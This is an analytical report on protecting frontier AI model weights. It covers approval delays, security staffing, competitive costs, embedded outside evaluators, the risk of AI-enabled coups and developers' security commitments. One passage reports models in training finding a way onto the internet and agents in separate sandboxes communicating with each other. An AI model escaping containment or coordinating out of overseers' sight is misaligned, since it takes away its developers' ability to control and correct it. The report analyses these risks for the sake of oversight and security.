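Waiting an hour for approval is a nuisance, but waiting two days could take up most of the group's time. Researchers would probably adapt before that happened, and they might do so in ways that weaken security, such as asking for longer permissions than they need or requesting access to every checkpoint at once in case they want it later.

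Now suppose the developer builds a pre-approved interface for routine fine-tuning and evaluation, which handles 80 per cent of requests without a wait. Each task done through the interface takes 15 minutes longer, and an approver spends ten minutes on each remaining request.

| Days lost per week | Every request needs approval | Interface handles 80% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers waiting | 30 | 6 |
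| Approvers reading requests | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Extra work in the interface | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 34.2 | 11.8 |

The interface saves about 22 working days a week. If four engineers spend three months (260 working days in total) building it, the developer recovers that time in about 12 weeks.

This calculation assumes that routine requests wait as long as unusual ones, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that the 160 routine requests wait an hour each and the 40 unusual ones wait two days. The average delay is still half a day, but the interface reduces the time lost to waiting only from 30 days to 24. After subtracting the extra work, it saves between four and five days a week, and the developer needs more than a year to recover the cost of building it. An interface that handled half of the unusual requests and none of the routine ones would save nearly three times as much.

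A developer should therefore find out which requests wait longest before it decides what to build. Its access logs already contain the times of requests and approvals. The developer would have to ask researchers how much of the waiting time they could use for other work, because the logs do not record that.

### Serving customers and repairing failures

A company that promises 99.9 per cent uptime for a public service can be offline for just under nine hours a year. If the service has 20 failures a year and approval adds 15 minutes to each, the approvals use up five of those hours. If someone on the on-call security team responds within two minutes, the total falls to at most 40 minutes a year.

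Many repairs do not require access to the weights. Engineers can often restore a service by restarting servers, returning to an earlier version of the software or moving customers to another site. If the security team approves these steps in advance, engineers need to request approval only when they fail.

SL4 also makes the service harder to change. Changes to the software that connects customers to the weights take effect only after the day's wait. RAND wants every connection to pass through specialised hardware that supports only a few simple functions and cannot run arbitrary code. It suggests chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure or, for connections that rarely change, chips with fixed circuits. Both are harder to modify than ordinary software, so a company that adds features every month would suffer much more than one that offers the same text service for years.

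At SL5, where security takes priority over availability, the ban on connecting outside devices could prolong a failure. If a repair takes three days, uptime for the year is at most 99.2 per cent. That might be acceptable for an internal research system, but a hospital or an emergency service that depended on the model would need a backup.

### Security staff and engineering speed

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security and "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected its ASL-3 standard to require. This is just above the 5 per cent that RAND sets for larger companies at SL3, but it might not be if security-adjacent roles were excluded.

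The security team's headcount does not include the time that other employees lose. In the example above, the 34 days a week spent on waiting and approvals equal the working time of almost seven full-time employees. The roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in 2026 also had to leave other work.

SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people. At least ten need practical experience with attacks by capable states, and RAND also wants a significant number of experts who can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Few people have those skills, so a developer might struggle to hire them even if it had the money.

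The security team would also be able to veto decisions about products, networks and the work environment that might weaken security. RAND calls this power "unreasonable" and recommends it. It would stop managers from making an exception whenever a deadline approached. But vetoing a nearly finished product could waste months of work, so the team would need to be involved from the start.

Automation may reduce some of this burden. Anthropic said that its stricter rules for code changes, with Claude helping to review routine ones, had not significantly reduced engineering speed, but it gave no measurements. The claim is plausible for small changes, since a model can read them immediately. It is little evidence of how long researchers wait for access to the weights, which still requires a second person's approval.

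### Whether a careful developer falls behind

If only one developer adopts these restrictions, it may lose ground to less careful competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem for AI development in general. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a call for a slowdown which acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone.

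Weight security does not fit this argument perfectly, because a developer that pays for it also protects its own lead. Suppose the developer is *L* months ahead of a rival, loses *x* months of progress in a year to security measures, and has a probability *p* of losing its whole lead to theft. Then

expected lead = (1 − *p*)(*L* − *x*).

Suppose a developer is six months ahead and restrictions reduce its yearly risk of theft from 20 to 5 per cent. Without the restrictions, its expected lead is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months. If the restrictions slow its work by 5 per cent, or 0.6 months a year, its expected lead is 0.95 × 5.4 = 5.1 months. The restrictions increase its expected lead as long as they slow its work by less than about 8 per cent.

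| Lead over the rival | Largest slowdown worth accepting if theft erases the whole lead | If theft erases half the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| 12 months | 15.8% | 7.7% |

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern would hold with other figures. In a close race, a developer has little lead to lose through theft, but delays still set it back just as much. Competitive pressure therefore weakens the case for security most when several companies are almost level. The last column may also be more realistic, because stolen weights give a rival one finished model but not the ability to build the next.

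A more serious weakness in the calculation is that the thief and the main competitor may be different. If a foreign state steals the weights, the developer may lose its lead over companies in that country, but probably not its lead over a competitor in its own city. Delays reduce its lead over both. A company that worries mainly about its nearest commercial competitor may therefore accept a risk of theft that its government would not. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public from misuse of a stolen model, which is a large part of the reason for protecting the weights.

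Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* argues that AI companies compare their security with that of ordinary start-ups when they should compare it with that of national defence projects. It says companies cannot wait a few years to prepare, even if the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, because they are already developing the techniques behind far more powerful models. This is a good reason to protect research ideas now, but a weaker reason to make every researcher wait for access to the current model.

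RAND gives a better reason to start securing the weights themselves early. Some measures at its highest security levels may take years to put in place, so a developer that waits until foreign states would target its models will be too late. A developer could begin with slow projects that cause little disruption to daily work, such as building interfaces and redesigning data centres, and tighten access rules as its models become more dangerous.

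Better tools would also reduce the competitive disadvantage, as the pre-approved interface did in the example, but engineers have to build them first. A company racing to release a model may keep postponing that work and go on losing time every week.

Shared rules would help because they would burden every company similarly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers are asking governments, competitors and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Their requests concern the pace of AI development, but companies would accept common security requirements more easily than a general slowdown because they could continue their research.

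### Collaboration and trust

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. They gave very different estimates of how useful, necessary or costly these measures would be.

At SL4, staff may not bring phones near the network, and they work on devices that can do much less than an ordinary laptop. They may discuss the system that protects the weights only in places the company considers secure. A researcher must check what colleagues are allowed to know before showing them an odd result over lunch or asking someone on another team to look at it. Each of these conversations may be worth little, but new ideas and corrections often come from people outside a project.

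Restrictions can also make colleagues suspicious of each other, especially of those from abroad. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that a large fraction of researchers at leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and warns that the Chinese government pressures people through their families and finances. It also says that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things is incompatible with the security that superintelligence would need.

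Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, although pressure on employees' families is a danger. A company that treated all its Chinese employees as suspects would insult many honest people, drive some of them to competitors and perhaps overlook an American thief. Employees who felt distrusted would also be less likely to report threats to the company.

Rules that apply to everyone avoid much of this harm. Anthropic's two-party control, for example, covers every employee who needs the weights, so nobody has to decide whether a particular colleague looks suspicious. The rule also protects honest employees, because there is less reason to threaten someone who cannot take the weights acting alone.

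At SL2, RAND wants staff to be able to report a lost or stolen device easily and without blame. At SL3, however, its suggested warning about prosecution also covers tampering that results from negligence. These messages conflict. An engineer who has accidentally put a checkpoint on the wrong server may try to delete it quietly instead of asking for help, in which case the security team will never learn whether anyone else copied it. A clear promise not to punish staff who promptly report honest mistakes would probably improve security more than the threat of prosecution.

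### Why smaller developers pay more

Many security costs are no lower for smaller companies. RAND's minimum of two dozen security staff at SL3 is more than 5 per cent of the workforce at any company with fewer than 480 employees.

| Total employees | Minimum security team at SL3 | Approximate team at SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 (24%) | 100 (the entire staff) |
| 480 | 24 (5%) | 100 (21%) |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
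| 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |

The work of building software is similarly fixed. In the first version of the delay example, it took about 12 weeks for an interface used by 100 researchers to save as much time as had gone into building it. For a company with ten researchers, the interface might take just as long to build but would save only a tenth as much time each week. Breaking even would take more than two years, by which time the company's models and tools would probably have changed.

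At SL4, RAND would also have the company vet its investors, so that none could pressure it into weakening its security. This burdens a start-up that needs money quickly more than a company that can choose among investors.

Few small developers need this much protection. A company gains little from SL3 if its models are no more capable than those anyone can download, and a small team may already have a short access list. Two-party authorisation is also inexpensive to implement in software, although in a team of five the only available approver may be the requester's friend or boss.

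The difficult case is a small company with a very capable model. It could share the cost of restricted interfaces with other companies, for example by using common open-source software, as long as each company reviewed the software carefully. RAND advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted security platforms, because companies that invest little in security are more likely to introduce new flaws than fix old ones by building their own systems. For many, this will mean renting protection from a large cloud company. That is cheaper and probably safer than doing everything themselves, but it makes them more dependent on a few much larger companies, some of which also compete with them.

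## Outside scrutiny and the concentration of control

Restricting access to model weights can also weaken the checks on the company that holds them. Academics, auditors and other outsiders may be unable to test its safety claims. Inside the company, fewer people may be in a position to notice its leaders misusing a model, or to refuse to help them.

### What outside researchers need

Anyone can query a released model through its public API, but tests run through the API's filters reveal little about what a thief could do with the weights. To learn that, an evaluator has to try what the thief would try, such as fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. Other research depends on activations, the numbers a model calculates internally while producing an answer.

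RAND designed its restricted interfaces for a developer's own staff, but most would suit outsiders too:

| Access | What an outsider can do with it | How to provide it without handing over the file |
|---|---|---|
| API | Measure abilities and test whether the model refuses dangerous requests | A private version without the public filters |
| Fine-tuning | Test whether further training removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities | Reviewed functions that never return the new weights |
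| Internal activations | Study which parts of the network cause a behaviour | Analysis on the developer's server, with an output limit |
| Full weights | Change any part of the model and use any tool | An isolated room at the developer's site |

Sending evaluators a copy of the weights would be riskier, because attackers target evaluators too. According to *Updates* from METR, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a full set of weights on an evaluator's server might well be the least protected copy.

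Confidential computing could allow remote testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test that runs inside a chip's protected area, using only code that both sides have approved. The evaluator does not see the weights, and the developer does not see the test questions. The hardware can help confirm that the evaluator is testing the same model that the developer uses elsewhere. The method works best when evaluators know in advance which tests they want to run. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

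Academic researchers probably lose more than established evaluators, since a developer has few places in a secure room and decides who gets them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, warned that limits on publishing weights could slow research on safety, bias and interpretability. It was considering government restrictions on open models, which would affect many more researchers than one company's decision to guard its best model. Academics can still experiment on open models, and some of their findings will apply to closed ones, but they cannot use an open model to check a company's claims about a closed one.

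### What embedded evaluators got in 2026

Even full access to the weights would not show an outsider how a company trained its model or whether it follows its own safety rules. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators could watch training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

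The agreements that followed vary a great deal:

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
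| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
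| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the insides of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to fulfilling the promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted.

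An earlier project shows how much redactions can matter. Before the embedding began, Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

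Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His reason is plausible, but METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers most need to see evidence when experts could reasonably disagree about what it means.

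The access still produced something outsiders could not have learned by themselves. METR also used a private version of Anthropic's August risk report to write its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement.

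OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls far short of an employee's. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A developer that wanted to hide a problem could leave it out of the agreed scope.

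Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Developers also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that depends on further invitations may hesitate to criticise them.

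This dispute has little to do with model weights. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Both companies could strictly control every copy of their weights and still let evaluators read incident records, question staff and publish criticism. The need to prevent theft is therefore a good reason to refuse outsiders a copy of the weights, but it does little to justify withholding information about how the company behaves.

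### Fewer people who could refuse

Limiting access to a few people may also remove a check on the company's leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from the research institute Forethought, argues that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. It names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

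The argument starts from the fact that leaders depend on other people. A coup needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that surpass top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons development could do much of that work instead. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

- AI systems that replace human staff might be loyal only to the leader of an institution.
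- Someone might build a secret loyalty into a model that many others use.
- A few people might gain exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities.

Securing model weights could worsen the danger of exclusive access. A chief executive could say that the newest model is too valuable to expose to theft, restrict it to a few trusted colleagues and remove its safeguards for their use. Most staff might not know what the model can do.

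No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI systems much more capable than any expert in these fields. But a company's leaders could use a weaker model to spy on critics or break into a competitor's network, and they too would benefit if there were few witnesses.

Each extra person with access to the weights raises the risk of a leak, but also the chance that someone will object to an abuse. If each person who knows about the abuse has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it or refusing to help, the chance that at least one of them objects is over 99 per cent with 100 people, 64 per cent with 20 and 23 per cent with five. These figures are illustrative and probably too high for small groups, because a leader planning an abuse would choose colleagues unlikely to object.

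However, the people who can copy the weights need not be the people who can see how the company uses the model. Letting many people copy the weights would be a poor way to watch the leadership, because a researcher who can read the file does not learn from it what the chief executive asks the model. A reviewer with access to the usage log might learn this, even without access to the weights. A developer can therefore cut the number of people who can copy the weights to 20 and let 100 or more see at least part of the log.

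### Restricting three different powers

A leader may be able to misuse a model without copying it, so a developer needs separate restrictions on copying the model, using it without safeguards, and changing the rules.

| Power | How a leader might abuse it | What could restrict it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Give the model to an ally or run it on private machines | Multi-party authorisation and output limits | Misusing the model on the company's own servers |
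| Using the model without safeguards | Plan a cyberattack or spy on critics | Approval and outside logging of every such session | Exempting an account from approval or logging |
| Changing the access rules | Remove the approver or switch off the log | Consent from outside management, a delay and an automatic alert to the board | Collusion between the leader and the outside approvers |

Most measures that protect weights restrict copying a model but not using it. Under an output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a leader would need years to copy out a large model but only moments to get a detailed plan for an attack from it. The power to change the rules matters most in the long run, because anyone who has it can also gain the power to copy the model and to use it.

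Two-party authorisation could bind executives as well as researchers, but only if the second person can safely refuse. An engineer whom the chief executive can dismiss is a weak check. The board could appoint an approver whom management cannot remove, and require their consent for using models without safeguards and for changing the rules. This should cause little delay, since executives rarely need to do either. The check would fail if the approver colluded with management, so the most dangerous requests should require several approvers who answer to different people.

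Logs can help if the board or an outside auditor can read them directly, because a summary from management would probably leave out management's own abuses. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes OpenAI's July incident as a test of the non-profit body that oversees safety at the company. Models in training had found a way onto the internet about two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in that followed, and staff had noticed agents from separate sandboxes communicating. Directors with direct access to the monitoring records would not have to wait for managers to pass on such a warning. They would still need their own technical staff, because few directors could interpret the records.

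Employees may notice abuse that does not appear in any log, but they have to feel safe reporting it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, fear can make employees less likely to report abuse. If it cuts each person's chance of objecting from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of 20 people objects falls from 64 to 40 per cent.

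A developer should therefore decide in advance which evaluators, directors and authorities its staff may contact, and promise not to punish staff who report concerns in good faith. Staff could describe an abuse without sharing weights or technical secrets, so allowing these reports need not weaken security much.

Another response is to let several organisations use a powerful model, which makes exclusive access less likely without creating a copy for each of them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies, including Apple and JP Morgan Chase, access to its Mythos model for defending computer systems. As a result, more organisations know what the model can do. But Anthropic still chooses which companies take part and can keep a stronger model for itself.

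### Checking an international agreement

Keeping weights in only a few places could make it easier for governments to check each other's promises about AI. Suppose two countries agree not to use a certain model for cyberattacks. Inspectors would have to watch every running copy, and a single copy they missed could defeat the agreement. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely.

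An output limit might help with both outside inspection and protecting the weights. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could send out text answers, but they could not efficiently join a large training run spread over several sites, because that requires exchanging huge amounts of data. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The slow connection would also delay a thief trying to remove the weights.

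These benefits depend on whether the other country can check the security for itself. A government will not accept its rival's assurance that no copies have left the building, and the rival's own register of copies proves little. Inspectors cannot search every drive in a country for a hidden copy, so they would also have to track AI chips, since nobody can run a large model at scale without them.

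Inspection creates a security risk because it brings foreign officials close to the most heavily guarded systems. One solution is a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, where inspectors could rerun parts of a declared task and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most of the verification methods they studied to need years of research. Physical inspections could begin sooner and often substitute for the missing technology, if governments were willing to allow them.

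Weight security could also make an agreement seem less necessary. Scher and Thiergart note that if strong security and chip export controls preserved the American lead, the US government could, at least for a time, control frontier development through domestic law alone. Other countries would then have to trust the US government and its companies. A developer that wanted its security to support an agreement would need to design it from the start so that foreign inspectors could check it, because they may not trust equipment that its owner has had years to alter.

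## What developers have promised and what laws require

No international agreement covers the protection of model weights, so the rules come from developers' own policies, a European code and a few American state laws. Few of these rules limit how many copies of the weights a company may keep or how many people may use them. Most call for a company to describe its security.

Anthropic's documents contain many commitments to security measures, claims that measures are already in place, and plans to introduce them, but very little confirmation from outside auditors that the measures work.

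### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic built its original policy on what it calls "if-then" commitments, which required certain protections if a model reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the ASL-3 security standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons, or one that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states.

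The 2025 policy also set out what Anthropic would do if it could not meet the ASL-3 standard in time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve a temporary measure that gave the same level of protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to delete weights.

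Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has revised the text several times since, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, has the same basic structure.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is largest for the most capable models. If a model can replace all of a company's AI researchers, or dramatically speeds up AI progress, Anthropic recommends that its developer have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For its own models at that point, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical development work, and publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed, but it does not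 promise SL4. This is clearly weaker than its 2025 policy, which required protection against states for a similar level of ability.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is weaker for weight security than for pausing, because weight security also protects a developer's own lead. But the 2025 policy linked the two by making a pause the penalty for weak security.

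Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead. In a close race, SL4 therefore remains only a recommendation unless Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are following it too.

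For current models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though it may change the specific measures. It also promises to either follow the practices described in its latest risk report or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Risk reports appear every three to six months, so Anthropic could loosen a control and the public might not learn of it for half a year.

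The industry recommendations go much further than Anthropic's own standard in protecting against insiders. For the most capable models, they call for controls that would prevent even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive, from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. The ASL-3 standard still does not cover threats from anyone who can request access to systems that process the weights.

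### Commitments, claims and plans

The table sets Anthropic's 2025 commitments beside the controls it said it had in 2026 and the improvements it was planning.

| | Commitment in the 2025 standard | Claim in 2026 | Plan as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where copies may be | Document how partners' sites meet the standard | Technical controls stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter | Improve physical security at data centres; run some models in isolated environments |
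| Who may have access | Minimise access to weights, with no figure given | A second employee approves requests; only approved company devices can connect | Harden internal systems by July 2027 |
| Monitoring | Manage logs, monitor assets and set traps for intruders | Central logs with automatic detection of unusual activity | Central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 |
| Attackers to stop | Most non-state attackers, insiders without access to the weights, and states using untargeted methods | Non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders | Research on stopping the best-resourced attackers |

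The claims come from a list of ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The storage restriction is the most relevant to centralisation, because it should stop an employee from putting a copy of the weights in a personal cloud account. It doesn't limit the number of copies inside the perimeter, which could contain many data centres. The device rule makes a stolen password less useful but doesn't reduce the number of employees who may log in.

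Anthropic says it has tried to align its security broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which are general standards for security and AI management. Auditors can check whether a company meets these standards, but passing an audit would not show that the company could stop a particular group from stealing its weights.

The 2025 policy called for more relevant checks. Anthropic expected independent experts to validate its assessment of the threats, auditors to test a sample of its controls, and skilled testers to try to break in. The results were to go to management, so the public would not necessarily have learned anything, even from a successful audit.

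Under the current policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers can check, for example, whether Anthropic published every report on time, but they do not assess whether someone could steal the weights. Anthropic must also give an outside expert a nearly complete version of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may publish their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

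According to rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. This may be the most informative statement about Anthropic's security, because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness. Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder, as it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, its models are improving faster than its defences, and each restriction on misusing its public service makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

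### Whether the plans will arrive in time

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets dated public goals for improving security. It promises to report on them but may change them. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to the systems that protect its weights and training. In October 2026, it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more of its software directly on physical servers.

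The July target may be too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI systems could automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends that the industry have security close to SL4 at that point, but its own main programme of improvements could still be months from completion. It hopes to meet most of its goals by then, on time or early.

Anthropic may also have trouble recognising that moment. One test is whether AI progress is at least twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly to the research, and whether automation plausibly explains much of the increase. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding uses a different baseline, so it doesn't show whether the test has been met, but it suggests that meeting it is no longer a remote possibility.

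Such plans can change a lot in a few months, as Anthropic's plans for isolated networks did. In April 2026, Anthropic began a project to simulate its main work on isolated networks with strict limits on remote connections. By May it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, and moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and used them to test how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. The project had not focused on physical security. Anthropic now plans to run finished models in isolated environments in the near future.

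A second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. A prototype now runs on live traffic, and Anthropic signs all internal traffic between its models and their users. The signing has detected one rare, harmless fault. The project should make it harder for an intruder to replace or alter a model unnoticed, but it does not stop anyone from copying the weights.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) also lists projects that the company considered in February and did not select. Three of them bear directly on access to weights:

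- a trial in which everyone, including researchers and staff who train models, would use APIs and never handle the raw weights;
- a study of whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its development;
- a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs.

The first idea dates back to at least October 2024, when Anthropic described non-binding plans to give researchers good tools "without direct access to model weights", according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). An API-only trial was still only a candidate 16 months later, which suggests that some staff were still working with raw weights in early 2026. Anthropic may have pursued the idea elsewhere in the company, but a trial would have produced much-needed evidence about how many researchers require the weights themselves.

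### What other developers promised in 2025

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 used RAND's scale. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 used the company's own scale. It required security that met OpenAI's "High" standard for any model with "High" capability, even during development.

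The other three companies described the attackers they aimed to stop, the people who would have access, or both. In August 2025, xAI said its security should stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Microsoft's February 2025 framework aimed to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and to limit access to the weights mainly to core research, safety and security teams. Meta's framework, published the same month, would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a critical-risk model to a small number of experts.

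Meta and Microsoft came closest to promising a short access list, but "a core research team" could mean 20 people or 200. Google DeepMind's approach is easier to compare with a published standard, though RAND's lists are also open to interpretation. Because SL2 does not cover insiders, a model Google DeepMind placed at SL2 might have had less protection from employees than one Microsoft classed as high-risk.

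Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The 2025 texts are therefore better evidence of how each company approached the problem than of what it is obliged to do now.

### How independent assessors rate the promises

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives quotations and reasons for every score.

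Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It was 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
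| Treating risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The category for treating risks includes protection against the theft of weights, safeguards against misuse and methods of showing that a model is safe, so the 21 per cent score covers more than security.

Under the criteria, companies score higher for promises that outsiders can check. A company should state how much risk it will accept, choose a measurable sign that a model has become more dangerous, and pair it with a measurable level of protection. For example, once a model passes a certain test of its ability to help with biological weapons, the security around its weights might have to withstand organised criminals for a year. If the company cannot reach that level, it should pause. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining the risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying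 how they would measure severity.

The companies' documented internal checks were also weak. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

These scores measure what a company has written down, which may be less or more than it actually does to protect its weights. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of defences would help a thief. But a company can say which attackers it intends to stop, and what it will do if it can't stop them, without revealing how its defences work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark also comes from an earlier paper that three of them helped to write, so companies that disagree with that paper's approach could dispute their low marks.

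The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, so the 34 per cent score does not apply to the current version. The new risk reports might raise the score for transparency, but replacing fixed security levels with a duty to make a strong argument would probably lower it on the criteria that reward measurable thresholds.

Opinions of the rewrite differed. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. thezvi was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and saw almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

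Both criticisms apply to security. An honest statement that Anthropic cannot stop states is more useful than a promise it would break. But if Anthropic had trained a model past the threshold without ASL-4 security under the 2025 policy, an outsider could have said that it had broken its word, whereas the same conduct might not break any promise under the 2026 policy.

### What the European code asks for

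The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets the law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

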